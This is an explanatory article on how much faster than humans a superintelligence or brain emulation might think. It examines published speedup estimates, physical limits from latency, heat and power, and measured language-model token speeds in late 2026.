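# The speed advantage of a superintelligence: subjective time and its strategic consequences

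## What the claim says and where it comes from

A machine has a speed advantage over a human when it does the same mental work in less clock time. Writers on artificial intelligence have discussed very large speed advantages since at least the 1980s, usually in connection with superintelligence. In his short essay *Superintelligence* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word to mean a general intellect far ahead of the best human minds in every field of thought that matters. The most common figure in this literature is a millionfold speed advantage. A machine that thought a million times faster than a person would do almost two years of thinking in a minute and about 19,000 years in a week, which is roughly the time since the height of the last ice age.

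### The arithmetic

Three quantities are enough to state the claim. Wall-clock time is time as an ordinary clock measures it, the same for everyone. The speedup factor, S, is the number of times faster than a human that a system does the same mental work. Subjective time is the time a human would need for the thinking that the system has done:

subjective time = S × wall-clock time

"Subjective" is the usual word, but it is slightly misleading, because the formula measures an amount of thinking and would hold even for a machine that felt nothing.

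| Speedup factor (S) | Subjective time in one minute | In one day | In one week | Wall-clock time per subjective year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 minutes | 10 days | 10 weeks | 36.5 days |
| 100 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 100 days | 1.9 years | 3.65 days |
| 10,000 | 6.9 days | 27 years | 190 years | 53 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 1.9 years | 2,700 years | 19,000 years | 31.5 seconds |
| 10,000,000 | 19 years | 27,000 years | 190,000 years | 3.15 seconds |

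These are calendar years, nights and weekends included, because a machine doesn't need to sleep. A person in a full-time job works perhaps 2,000 hours a year, so one calendar year of unbroken machine thinking holds more than four years of someone's working life. This difference explains why published versions of the claim don't always agree. Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014) has the best-known version, which says that a mind sped up a million times could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* reproduces the passage. Eight hours times a million is 913 calendar years, so the figure is about right as clock time but too low by a factor of four in human working years.

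The same passage describes a mind running at 10,000 times human speed, which could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. The arithmetic supports both examples, since a book that takes a person eight hours to read would take 2.9 seconds, and a four-hour afternoon would allow 40,000 hours of thinking, or twenty years of full-time work.

Bostrom's third example is less accurate. He imagines a friend dropping a teacup, and says that the fast mind could watch it sink towards the carpet over "several hours", with time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. An object that falls from a height h lands after √(2h/g) seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. From one metre, that is 0.45 seconds, which a mind running at 10,000 times human speed would experience as about 4,500 seconds, or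 75 minutes. For the fall to seem to last three hours, the friend would have to drop the cup from nearly six metres, or the mind would have to run at about 24,000 times human speed. An error of a factor of two or three does not affect Bostrom's argument.

### Where the million comes from

K. Eric Drexler, the American engineer who popularised the idea of nanotechnology, published a detailed version of the claim in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined engineers copying the brain's neural structure, part for part, in much faster materials. He estimated a millionfold speedup by comparing how fast signals travel along nerves and along wires, and he called the estimate crude. His hypothetical machine was a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug, full of cooling channels, which drew fifteen megawatts and heated three tons of water a minute to boiling point. Every ten seconds it would complete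 as much design work as a human engineer does in a year of eight-hour days. The arithmetic is correct, since ten seconds times a million is about 2,800 hours, or 347 eight-hour days. Drexler's year takes ten seconds, rather than the 31.5 in the table, because he counted only the engineer's working hours. He also thought that a more compact device, with shorter signal paths, could be more than ten million times faster than the brain if engineers could keep it cool.

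Drexler anticipated the objection that engineers have to test things. He conceded that experiments would slow such a machine, "but not so much as one might expect", because it could also use assemblers, molecular machines that would build objects to exact specifications. With assemblers, he argued, designers could calculate much of what they now have to find out by trial, build small apparatus in minutes, and run a million ordinary experiments at once. His forecast of a great leap in technology therefore depends on two inventions, the sapphire brain and the assembler, and both remain hypothetical.

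Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of the most prominent writers on the dangers of AI, used subjective time as a unit for measuring progress. In *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (2001), he asked what happens to the two-year doubling of computing speed once computers do the research. He suggested that the doubling perhaps takes two subjective years of work, however little clock time that is. Papworth (2005) quoted these lines in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, for readers mainly interested in online communities. Yudkowsky returned to fast minds in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), a chapter in an Oxford volume on global catastrophes, where he sketched how one might obtain powerful new technology in about a week.

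*Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, an essay from the online forum LessWrong, describes what such a mind would experience. It would live through a subjective year every thirty seconds, and watching a person walk to work would be like watching grass grow. This comparison is also nearly right. A walker slowed down a million times covers about twelve centimetres in a subjective day, which is faster than most grass grows but typical of bamboo.

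Some estimates are lower than a million. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for 10,000, which they say the hardware of the day would already allow after a generous discount for the complexity of neurons. All the large figures, including theirs, come from comparing parts of brains with parts of computers, not from timing a machine as it thought. Several writers have repeated the million figure over forty years, but their agreement is not independent evidence for it, because they share a method and would all be wrong if it were unsound.

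### Speed, numbers and quality

Speed is only one way for an intellect to surpass ours. *Superintelligence 5*, a post written for an online reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book, summarises the book's three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human intellect can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, just as humans can do things that other animals can't.

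*Speed superintelligence*, Pablo's entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines the speed form by comparison with a typical human mind. A system that was only faster would never have a thought that a person could not have had, given as many hours and a good enough memory. Bostrom nevertheless holds that the three forms of superintelligence have the same "indirect reach", meaning that although they are initially good at different tasks, each could eventually develop the others. For example, a fast mind could use some of its subjective centuries to design a better one.

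The difference between speed and numbers matters more for what follows, and two terms from computing make it precise. Serial speed is how quickly a system can do steps that each need the result of the one before. Throughput is the total work it does per second across everything running in parallel. *Superintelligence 5* illustrates the difference with a search for a fact on the internet. Someone who worked at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time. Ten ordinary people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one, unless they had a clever way to divide the search.

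Companies have the same weakness. If somebody steals chewing gum from a shop, an employee can react at once, but the organisation as a whole cannot think about the theft that quickly. It can only apply the thinking that went into its procedures months or years earlier. A large firm has enormous throughput but rather poor serial speed. The post infers that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable group at anything the group can do. It considers one exception, that groups bring together people with different knowledge and approaches, but gives this little weight, arguing that one fast mind could try varied approaches in turn. That dismissal seems too quick, since it is an open question whether a single mind can supply the disagreement that a group does.

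Drexler's figures show how the two quantities trade off. A mind that runs at a million times human speed on fifteen megawatts uses fifteen watts for each human-speed equivalent. He also remarked that a large power station could run ten thousand minds, each at ten thousand times human speed, which would take 1.5 gigawatts at that rate. The same station could instead run a hundred minds at a million times human speed, or a hundred million at ordinary speed, assuming, as his design does, that a thought takes the same energy at any speed. Throughput is the same in all three cases, at a hundred million years of thinking per calendar year. But if a problem consists of ten thousand steps, each of which takes a person a day and needs the previous answer, the hundred million ordinary minds would need 27 years, because only one of them could work at a time. A mind at ten thousand times human speed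 would need a day, and one at a million times would need about fourteen minutes.

A single factor S makes most sense for whole brain emulation, a computer program that reproduces the workings of a particular human brain. As Bostrom describes it, technicians would scan a brain in thin slices and build a detailed three-dimensional map of its neurons and their connections. They would then run the result on a large enough computer, with models of how the basic elements behave. If that worked, the emulation would go through the same mental steps as the original person. A computer twice as fast would make every step take half as long, so one number would describe the speed of the whole mind. On a slow enough computer, that number could be below one. An AI system of some other design takes different steps from a person. It might translate a long document in seconds and then spend longer than a person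 would on a problem that a child finds easy, so it has a different S for each kind of work and no S for work it cannot do.

### When only part of a task gets faster

Few tasks consist of thinking alone. Bostrom's fast mind can order a new teacup before the old one lands, but if the shop takes two days to deliver, the mind waits 55 subjective years for it. Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the effect of such waits on a task as a whole:

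overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/S)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and S is that part's speedup. The remaining share, 1 − p, takes as long as before.

If a scientist spends 90 days of a 100-day research project thinking and 10 waiting for laboratory results, p is 0.9. With S at 10, the project takes 19 days, which is 5.3 times faster. With S at 100, the overall speedup is 9.2. With S at a million, it is within a hundredth of a percent of 10, which is the limit because the 10 days of waiting remain. A mind at that speed would experience those 10 days as 27,000 years. Almost all of the benefit comes by the time S reaches 100, and raising S from there to a million saves less than a day.

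The law takes the division of the task as given, and people can reasonably disagree about that division. Drexler's argument about assemblers is in effect that the laboratory would speed up too and calculation would replace many of the experiments. If he is right, p is much closer to one than we would estimate from today's laboratories. With p at 0.9999, a mind that thinks a million times faster would finish the project about 9,900 times faster, which is still only about a hundredth of the speedup in its thinking.

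### Four claims in one sentence

The statement that a machine could think a million times faster than a human usually combines four claims, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for the others.

The most modest claim is that the components are faster. Bostrom asserts only this when he writes that an artificial neuron can run a million times faster than a biological one. In the same essay, he adds that better architectures and learning algorithms may matter more than speed.

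The claim that a machine thinks faster than a brain is stronger than the claim that its components are faster. Drexler makes the stronger claim about his sapphire engineer. It follows from fast components only if the machine doesn't need so many more sequential steps than a brain that they cancel the gain. Drexler's inference is natural for an exact copy of a brain's structure, since if all the parts work the same way but faster, so does the whole, but for any other design someone has to show that thought would be faster too.

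*Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* goes further and holds that such a mind would *experience* a millionfold stretching of time. The disagreement here is about consciousness, and no measurement of output could settle it, because a system might produce a year's worth of engineering in half a minute without experiencing anything. Whether fast minds have this experience matters a great deal for how we ought to treat them, but much less for what they could do to anyone else, since a rival who has to respond to a year's worth of plans is in the same position either way.

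The remaining claim is that more power follows: more discoveries, more wealth, victory in a conflict. This requires fast thought, problems that thought can solve, and a world that responds soon enough for the answers to be useful. The history of science gives some reason for caution about the second requirement. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter reported that, by his own count, significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He attributed this to a scientific community that cannot absorb most of what it produces. Others answered that earlier scientists had taken the easy problems, and a physicist who worked on graphene said each experiment in that field had to be far more complicated than the last. The commenter's counts, which he had not put online, concern a growing number of scientists rather than faster ones,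 so they are better evidence about throughput than about serial speed. If the graphene physicist is right, though, a fast mind would also run into the harder problems, and sooner.

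## From fast components to fast thought

Electronic components are millions of times faster than biological ones, both in how often they can act and in how quickly signals pass between them. A 2-gigahertz processor's clock ticks two billion times a second, while a fast neuron fires perhaps 200 times a second, so the clock is ten million times faster. The quickest nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres per second, while light travels at 300 million metres per second, about 2.5 million times faster. Hardly anyone disputes these figures, but people disagree about how much of the advantage remains when the components are used to think.

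### Choosing what to compare

The ratio of a computer's clock speed to a neuron's firing rate depends heavily on the figures used. In *Brain Efficiency*, a technical post on the physics of brains and chips, Jacob Cannell compares a one-gigahertz computer with a neuron firing at an upper limit of 1,000 times a second, and gets a ratio of one million. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, estimates that an average human neuron fires only 0.1 to 2 times a second, which would make a 2-gigahertz clock one to twenty billion times faster. But a person can react to a noise long before an average neuron would next fire, so the average rate is a poor measure of how quickly the brain takes a step.

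Robin Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, a book about a future economy of brain emulations, or "ems", uses reaction times instead. In the chapter *Scales*, he notes that a neuron usually takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, whereas the fastest electronic circuits switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second, about ten billion times quicker. He then asks how many of these switching times a program would need to work out whether one neuron fires. If the answer is 10,000, the emulation runs about a million times faster than the brain. His reasoning generalises to

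S = T / (k × t)

where T is the time the brain takes for a step, t is the time the machine takes for one operation, and k is the number of operations the machine has to do one after another to reproduce that step. With Hanson's figures, S comes to 1.3 million. However, his value for t belongs to the fastest single circuits known, and no processor runs at that rate. At one gigahertz, where t is a nanosecond (a billionth of a second), the same program would be only 2,000 times faster than the brain.

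### A thousand operations per spike

Yudkowsky and Soares explain their own figure of 10,000 in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while even fast neurons fire only about a hundred times a second, so at least ten million transistor operations fit between one spike and the next. Yudkowsky and Soares allow 1,000 sequential operations for the work of a single spike, which leaves a speedup of 10,000.

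The allowance is deliberately generous. It leaves room for hundreds of transistors to record how strongly a neuron is firing, and for the spike to meet 999 influences along its path, each changing it in a way that depends on the one before. The thousand includes only sequential operations, so if a neuron needed a million transistors working in parallel, the machine would be bigger and hotter but not slower.

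The allowance covers the passage of a spike but not the neuron's "decision" to fire. Yudkowsky and Soares say they would be surprised if that decision took well over a thousand more sequential operations. If it took exactly a thousand, and these could start only after the others had finished, the speedup would drop to 5,000. The machine would slow to human speed only if each spike took ten million sequential operations, so their conclusion can hold even if the estimate of k is quite far off. I think the weak point is the claim that 2025 hardware is enough. Although the transistors exist, nobody has built a machine with separate circuits for every neuron, and the estimate makes no allowance for the time signals would take to travel around it.

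### Erdil's objection

In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, the AI researcher Ege Erdil (2024) argues that a clock tick is far too short to be a useful unit of machine thought. His example is Nvidia's A100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) of the kind that runs most AI models, whose clock runs at 1.41 gigahertz. Reading a number from the chip's nearest memory cache takes about 30 ticks, and reading from the next cache takes 200 to 350. Neural networks consist mainly of matrix multiplications, which multiply grids of numbers and add up the results. Even the smallest matrix multiplication takes the A100 about 4.5 microseconds (millionths of a second), or more than 6,000 ticks, because of memory delays and the overhead of starting a job. A multiplication large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds.

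A language model writes one token at a time, and a token is about three quarters of an English word. For each token, a typical large model must work through about 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that cannot overlap. Two hundred multiplications at 100 microseconds each take 20 milliseconds, so the model can produce 50 tokens a second. The operator can serve many users during the same 20 milliseconds, but this does not speed up any single text, because each token depends on all the earlier ones.

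Erdil describes fifty tokens a second as not too far from human reading speed. That is about 37 words a second, and Cannell says a person takes in about five. The model is therefore seven or eight times faster than a person, far short of ten million times.

The calculation is based on the chips and models of 2024, so measurements of current systems supersede it. It also reflects a commercial choice to use more of the chips' capacity rather than maximize speed. If all 200 multiplications took the minimum of 4.5 microseconds, a token would take 0.9 milliseconds and the model would write 1,100 tokens a second. To approach that speed, the operator would have to spread the model over many more chips and leave most of their capacity idle.

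Erdil prefers to compare total capacity. He cites an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, about as many as Nvidia's H100 chip, while using 20 watts to the chip's 700. That much computing power could run a 2024 language model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second, so he sees no meaningful sense in which these models think faster than people. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that published a long study of the brain's computing power, warns that such numbers "should be held lightly". Capacity also measures throughput, so the comparison leaves the question of serial speed open.

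His point about quality is harder to answer. A model with fewer layers writes faster but less well, and GPT-3.5 had shorter delays than the more capable GPT-4. If raw speed were the only measure, a pocket calculator would count as a faster thinker than either. In the discussion under his post, Erdil gave the example of chess in 1997, when IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue was about as strong as the world champion, Garry Kasparov. He argued that the weaker chess programs on ordinary computers could have matched the best humans only with orders of magnitude more time per move. A home computer of that year had a clock about a million times faster than a neuron, but by his account it needed more time than Kasparov to play equally well, because it had to examine so many more positions. Another commenter doubted that extra time would have been enough, since the machines had little memory and people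 search far more selectively. If the commenter is right, the home computer had no speedup factor for world-class chess, because it couldn't have played at that level however long it was given.

### What other hardware could do

Most of the delays in Erdil's calculation are specific to GPUs, which reuse the same circuits for each layer and keep fetching numbers from memory. Matrix multiplication itself needs very few sequential steps. All the products can be computed at once, and Anders Sandberg explains how to add them quickly in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), a paper on the consequences of faster computing. With enough processors, one adds the numbers in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on, so the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of terms. Ten thousand terms take 14 rounds. If the multiplying and each round of adding take ten clock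 ticks, a one-gigahertz machine would need 150 nanoseconds per matrix multiplication, or 30 microseconds for 200 of them. This is nearly 700 times less than 20 milliseconds, but it excludes the time signals spend in transit.

In a reply to Erdil, an engineer who works on chips for running AI models described a machine of this kind, with a separate multiplier for every connection in the network. An H100 has the equivalent of about 564,000 multipliers, so a network with 175 billion connections, the size of GPT-3, would need 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100. The engineer estimated that the machine could run one to two million times faster than the brain, but did not expect anyone to build it, because owners earn more from silicon when many users share it at lower speeds.

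Erdil answered that the speed of light would limit how fast such a machine could run. A network with 10^15 connections, closer to the size of a brain, would cover about two square kilometres at the H100's density. Light takes 3.3 microseconds to travel one kilometre, so a single clock for the whole machine could tick only about 300,000 times a second, or 300 times the 1,000 steps a second that the engineer had assumed for the brain. The engineer replied that this limit would apply only to a single chip with a single clock, whereas the machine would consist of some 10,000 chips, with a cluster of them computing each layer and many optical links between them.

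This reply deals with the clock but not with the time a signal takes to get from input to output. The engineer estimates that 187 milliseconds of a human reaction are available for neural processing. A machine a million times faster would have 187 nanoseconds, in which light travels 56 metres. If the path ran the width of a machine 1.3 kilometres across, light would take 4.4 microseconds to travel it, which would limit the speedup for that reaction to about 40,000. Stacking the silicon would shorten the path but make the machine harder to cool.

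### How few steps a thought needs

Neurons are slow, so the brain can take only a few steps in anything it does quickly. People can recognise an object in well under a second, and if each step takes about ten milliseconds, there is time for a hundred steps at most. Researchers who modelled the mind with artificial neural networks called this the hundred-step rule. *Computing with structured connectionist networks* presents it as a major constraint on any computational model of behaviour, and adds that the best AI programs for the same tasks were far less general and needed millions of steps.

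The rule suggests that a mind built on the brain's pattern could run very fast. If each of the hundred steps takes a thousand operations, the figure Yudkowsky and Soares use, the total is 100,000 operations, which a one-gigahertz machine could finish in a tenth of a millisecond. A program that solved the same problem in some other way, with ten billion operations in sequence, would take ten seconds on the same machine and be slower than a person.

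Cannell also argues that the brain already uses close to the smallest possible number of steps, so no AI could think much faster than an artificial brain on the same hardware. This would limit how much speed a better design could add, but it would not limit machines to human speed, because an artificial brain could itself be very fast. His evidence comes mostly from vision, which evolution has had a long time to refine. He accepts that the brain is probably inefficient at more recent tasks, such as multiplying large numbers. On those tasks, a machine could use fewer steps as well as take each step faster.

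### Size and heat

Better chip design can remove cache delays, but the speed of light and the need to get rid of heat would still limit how fast a machine could run. In a brain-like machine running at a million times human speed, each signal would have to arrive in a millionth of the time it takes in the brain. The fastest fibres carry a signal across 15 centimetres of brain in 1.25 milliseconds, and a fibre that conducts at ten metres per second takes 15 milliseconds. In a millionth of those times, 1.25 and 15 nanoseconds, light travels 37 centimetres and 4.5 metres. The machine would therefore have to fit within a few metres, and its fastest connections would have to be shorter than half a metre. Electrical signals on circuit boards travel at about half the speed of light, which halves both distances.

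Switching speed is a much looser limit. Sandberg reports that semiconductor and optical devices can switch in about a trillionth of a second. Molecular devices could in principle make 10^15 transitions a second before the energy involved broke their chemical bonds, and he estimates that current computers are about 100,000 times slower than that. But a device with a cycle that short could exchange signals only with parts less than 300 nanometres away, so very fast computation has to be confined to a tiny space.

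The brain runs on about 20 watts. A machine that used the same energy for each thought would draw 20 megawatts at a million times human speed, close to the 15 megawatts Drexler gave for his sapphire brain. If it needed an H100's 700 watts to run at human speed, it would draw 700 megawatts, as much as a large power station produces. Even this figure is too low for conventional chips, because an H100 matches the brain only in estimated operations per second and has far too little memory to hold a brain-sized network. Cannell calculates that moving all the connection strengths of such a network three centimetres from memory to processor would take almost three kilojoules per update, or 300 kilowatts at a hundred updates a second. Running a million times faster would take 300 gigawatts, so a very fast brain would need its memory and processing in the same place.

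The easiest way to cool a machine is to spread it out, but that lengthens the signal paths. For a given design, power rises in proportion to S, while the permitted width falls as 1/S and the surface area as 1/S². The heat each square metre must shed therefore rises with the cube of S. In a sphere two metres across, 20 megawatts comes to about 160 watts per square centimetre of surface, somewhat more than a desktop processor gives off, and 700 megawatts comes to 5,600. Designers could pump water through the interior, but removing 700 megawatts would take two tonnes of water a second if it warmed by 80 degrees on the way, and the pipes would push the circuits further apart.

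At 10,000 times human speed, the problem almost disappears, and a data centre could house the machine. It would draw 200 kilowatts at the brain's efficiency or seven megawatts at the H100's, and it could be 37 metres wide before even the fastest signals were too slow to keep up.

One of Erdil's critics used heat as an argument *for* fast machines. A desktop processor gives off roughly 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre and a brain about 0.01, so silicon can handle 100,000 times as much power in the same space, and chip designers usually use extra power to increase speed. This suggests that biology left a lot of room for improvement. But the processor is only one millimetre thick, so it can shed heat through a large face. A solid litre of such processors would produce a megawatt of heat, and most of it would be generated far from any surface.

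A separate question is whether a machine could run on much less than the brain's 20 watts. In a passage quoted by a commenter on *True Sources of Disagreement*, Yudkowsky wrote that neurons give off about a million times the theoretical minimum heat for a one-bit operation, so it should be possible to run a brain a million times faster without exotic physics. The commenter pointed out that this minimum applies only to irreversible operations. Cannell, by contrast, puts the brain within about a factor of ten of the practical limit, largely because sending signals along wires takes energy, and explains its slowness as the efficient choice for a limited power supply. By his figures, a gigahertz brain would use ten megawatts, and at its present size it would reach temperatures well above those at the Sun's surface.

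Cannell's limit held up poorly under scrutiny. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports on a public contest, partly funded by Cannell, for the best technical arguments about his claims. One entrant calculated that an ordinary coaxial cable a hundred metres long could lose as little as 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, about 200 times less than Cannell's minimum of 10. The entrant agreed that real chips, unlike the thick cable, use 10 to 100 femtojoules, but attributed this to engineering constraints. Steven Byrnes, another winner, rejected the model behind the minimum, which treats a wire as a chain of tiny tiles that each lose energy copying the bit. The organiser had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, but came to think the tile model was probably invalid. The dispute bears more on how much power a fast mind needs than on how fast it can think. A mind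 running a million times faster than a human's would need at least ten megawatts if Cannell is right, and possibly less if he is wrong.

### Fast minds and distance

A fast mind would also experience long delays when communicating with distant places. Sandberg points out that communication, unlike computation, is already close to its physical limit, since optical fibre carries signals at about 70 per cent of the speed of light. New York and London are about 5,600 kilometres apart, so a message and its reply need at least 53 milliseconds in fibre, or about 60 if the cable takes a slightly longer route. A mind running at a million times human speed would experience 60 milliseconds as nearly 17 hours.

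| Distance | Round trip in fibre | Subjective wait at S = 1,000 | At S = 10,000 | At S = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 metres | 95 nanoseconds | 0.1 milliseconds | 1 millisecond | 0.1 seconds |
| 15 kilometres | 143 microseconds | 0.14 seconds | 1.4 seconds | 2.4 minutes |
| New York to London | 60 milliseconds | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 17 hours |

Hanson uses the same reasoning to work out where ems could live. He assumes that a meeting in virtual reality goes well as long as the signal delay is shorter than the participants' reaction times, so ems running at a thousand times human speed would have to be within 15 kilometres of one another. At a million times human speed, the limit would be 15 metres. Two such minds on different continents could exchange messages, but the delays would be too long for a conversation. A group that wanted to think together would have to share a building,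 and would need to remove the heat that all its members produced there.

### What speed costs

Hanson expects the cost of running an em to be proportional to its speed, over a range from about a millionth of human speed to about a million times human speed. An em that thinks twice as fast would cost twice as much per hour, so the price of a subjective year would stay the same. If an hour at human speed cost a dollar, an hour at a million times human speed would cost a million dollars and contain 114 years of thinking.

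The cost of running a brain emulation, or em, rises nearly in proportion to its speed, up to a point, because the brain does so much in parallel. An electronic circuit is far faster than a neuron, so it can simulate many neurons in turn. Doubling the number of circuits halves the number of neurons each one handles, which doubles the em's speed. This stops working once each circuit simulates only one neuron, and after that only faster circuits help. In *Scales*, Hanson calls the highest speed at which cost is still nearly proportional the "top cheap" speed. His blog post *Fast Em Bosses* places it at perhaps a million times human speed. Above it, each extra one per cent of speed adds more than one per cent to the cost, and this premium grows without limit as speed approaches a maximum of perhaps a billion times human speed. Very slow ems are poor value because, as AI Impacts' *Time flies when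 robots rule the earth* explains, an em at half speed needs half the computing but just as much memory.

Hanson makes the million-fold speedup conditional on energy and cooling being cheap enough to make the fastest circuits worth using. That condition is hard to meet. If heat per unit of surface rises with the cube of speed in a machine that has to stay compact, cooling will probably become disproportionately expensive well before the circuits reach their limit. Hanson already expects cooling pipes to fill about half the volume of em cities, where he expects most ems to run at around a thousand times human speed.

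Hanson thinks demand would also keep ems (brain emulations) running well below their maximum speed. *Fast Em Bosses* lists reasons to pay for speed, such as a race against a competing project, or a large piece of software that one mind could write more coherently than a team. But ems who often talk to one another would want similar speeds, and the faster they ran, the fewer partners they could reach without an awkward delay. Hanson suggests that as firms and cities grew, their top speeds would tend to fall.

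### Which speedups are plausible

We cannot tell from hardware alone whether anyone will find a program that does what a human mind does. If someone does, it seems likely to run 10 to 100 times faster than a human mind on fairly ordinary hardware. The main exception would be a program that reached human quality only through very long searches, as chess programs once did. One commenter who agreed with much of Erdil's criticism still expected future AI systems to look up tax law, draft job advertisements and redesign prototypes 10 to 100 times faster than a human founder, wherever they did not have to wait for other people.

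A speedup of 1,000 to 10,000 would require specialised machines, with memory beside the processors and enough circuits to work on a whole layer at once, and a program that needs about as few sequential steps as the brain does. No one has built such a machine, but its size and power use would be within the range of existing data centres, so the obstacles are design and money. Yudkowsky and Soares's 10,000 is a reasonable estimate of what transistors permit. Erdil's 50 tokens a second does not contradict it, because that figure is for one kind of chip running one kind of model.

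A millionfold speedup leaves very little time for each step. If a step in the brain takes ten milliseconds, the machine has ten nanoseconds to reproduce it, or ten ticks of a one-gigahertz clock, and those ten nanoseconds must also cover the time signals spend in transit. Circuits as fast as the ones Hanson cites could perform more than 6,000 operations in that time, but the machine would have to run them throughout a space a few metres wide and carry away at least tens of megawatts of heat, unless it used less energy per thought than the brain does. Nothing in known physics rules this out. A speedup of ten million, calculated by dividing 2 gigahertz by 200 hertz, is harder to defend because it leaves only one clock tick for everything that happens between two spikes.

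## How fast AI systems work today

In late 2026, the leading language models write roughly 45 to 145 tokens a second for each user in ordinary service, and specialised chips run some models at thousands of tokens a second. A fast typist writes fewer than three. The model speeds come from working systems, unlike the estimates for brain-like hardware, but they measure only writing speed, and a model may have to write a great deal to complete one task correctly.

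### What sets the delay

A language model consists of layers of simple arithmetic units, joined by connections of different strengths. Training sets these strengths, called weights. To write a token, the chips pass the latest text through every layer in turn and compute a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and starts again.

In each pass the chips have to fetch weights from memory. A large model also occupies several chips, which must stop in every layer to combine their partial results. This gives a rough lower limit:

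time per token ≥ (bytes of weights read / memory bandwidth) + (layers × communication delay per layer)

Memory bandwidth is the total number of bytes the chips can read per second. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) gives a fuller version of the formula, with figures for Nvidia's H100 chip. The formula and figures are enough to estimate the speed of Kimi K2.6, a model with downloadable weights released by the Beijing company Moonshot AI in April 2026.

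According to VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026), Kimi K2.6 has a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token. It is a "mixture of experts", in which each token uses eight of 384 small networks, plus one that all tokens share. At four bits a weight, the chips read 16 gigabytes per token, and the whole model takes up 500 gigabytes, which fits on eight H100s. Each H100 can read its 80 gigabytes of memory in about 24 milliseconds, so the eight together could read 16 gigabytes in 0.6 milliseconds.

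Communication takes longer. The chips combine results after each of four successive multiplications in a layer, and Erdil's formula for Nvidia's software gives about nine microseconds for each exchange within a server of eight chips. A model with 60 layers needs 240 exchanges, which take 2.2 milliseconds. The total is 2.8 milliseconds per token, or about 360 tokens a second, and communication accounts for nearly four-fifths of the time.

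Adding chips shortens the time spent reading the model's weights, but each exchange between chips then involves more of them and takes longer, so beyond a certain number every extra chip slows the model down. Assuming an optimistic one microsecond per hop between chips, Erdil estimates that Llama 3 8B, which has eight billion weights, reaches a top speed of 966 tokens a second on 11 H100s. He estimates 234 on 26 chips for the 70-billion version and 86 on 79 chips for Google's older PaLM, which has 540 billion weights. As a rule of thumb, a model that, like these, uses all its weights for every token runs half as fast when it has four times as many.

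### Many users on the same chips

Few operators would give eight H100s to one user. Once the chips have fetched a weight, they can apply it to many users' texts before fetching the next, and the group of texts they handle together is called a batch. In the simplest case, with one chip and short texts, extra users cost almost nothing until arithmetic takes as long as reading. Erdil gives the batch size at which this happens as

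b* = p × C / (2 × B)

where p is the number of bytes per weight, C the chip's arithmetic operations per second and B its memory bandwidth. For an H100 with two-byte weights, b* is about 300.

Real services slow down well before that. The chips must also read a separate store of intermediate results for each user's text, and they exchange more results with each added user. In a mixture of experts, different users' tokens also use different experts. If each token uses a fraction 1/s of the experts, a batch of b users uses on average a fraction 1 − (1 − 1/s)^b of them. For Kimi K2.6, s is 48, so one user needs about 2 per cent of the experts and a hundred users need 88 per cent.

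The chips then have to read about 440 gigabytes per pass instead of 16, which takes 16.5 milliseconds. Communication delay adds 2.2 milliseconds, and Erdil allows another 16 microseconds per exchange for the traffic of a hundred users, which brings the time per token to 22.5 milliseconds. Each user gets 44 tokens a second instead of 360, but the server produces 4,400 in all, so a token costs about a twelfth as much.

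Actual services seem to make this choice. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis timed Kimi K2.6 on many of them, and the ratios that VentureBeat reports imply about 146 tokens a second for the fastest provider using GPUs and 43 for the median. The median is close to 44 partly by luck, since providers use different chips and batch sizes.

Customers can also pay to share hardware with fewer people. SemiAnalysis' *Cerebras Faster Tokens Please* describes how the leading laboratories now sell the same weights in fast, priority, standard and batch tiers. Edwards (2026), in *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips*, put the premium mode of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 2.5 times its standard speed of 68.2 tokens a second, or about 170.

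### Speeds measured in late 2026

The most capable models are not especially fast. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists OpenAI's flagship at 45 tokens a second at its highest effort setting, and Artificial Analysis had earlier measured 54. LLMBase's *AI Model Ranking (LLM Leaderboard)* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 97 tokens a second and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 143, and a later edition lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 85. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them per token, writes 78 tokens a second, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed*.

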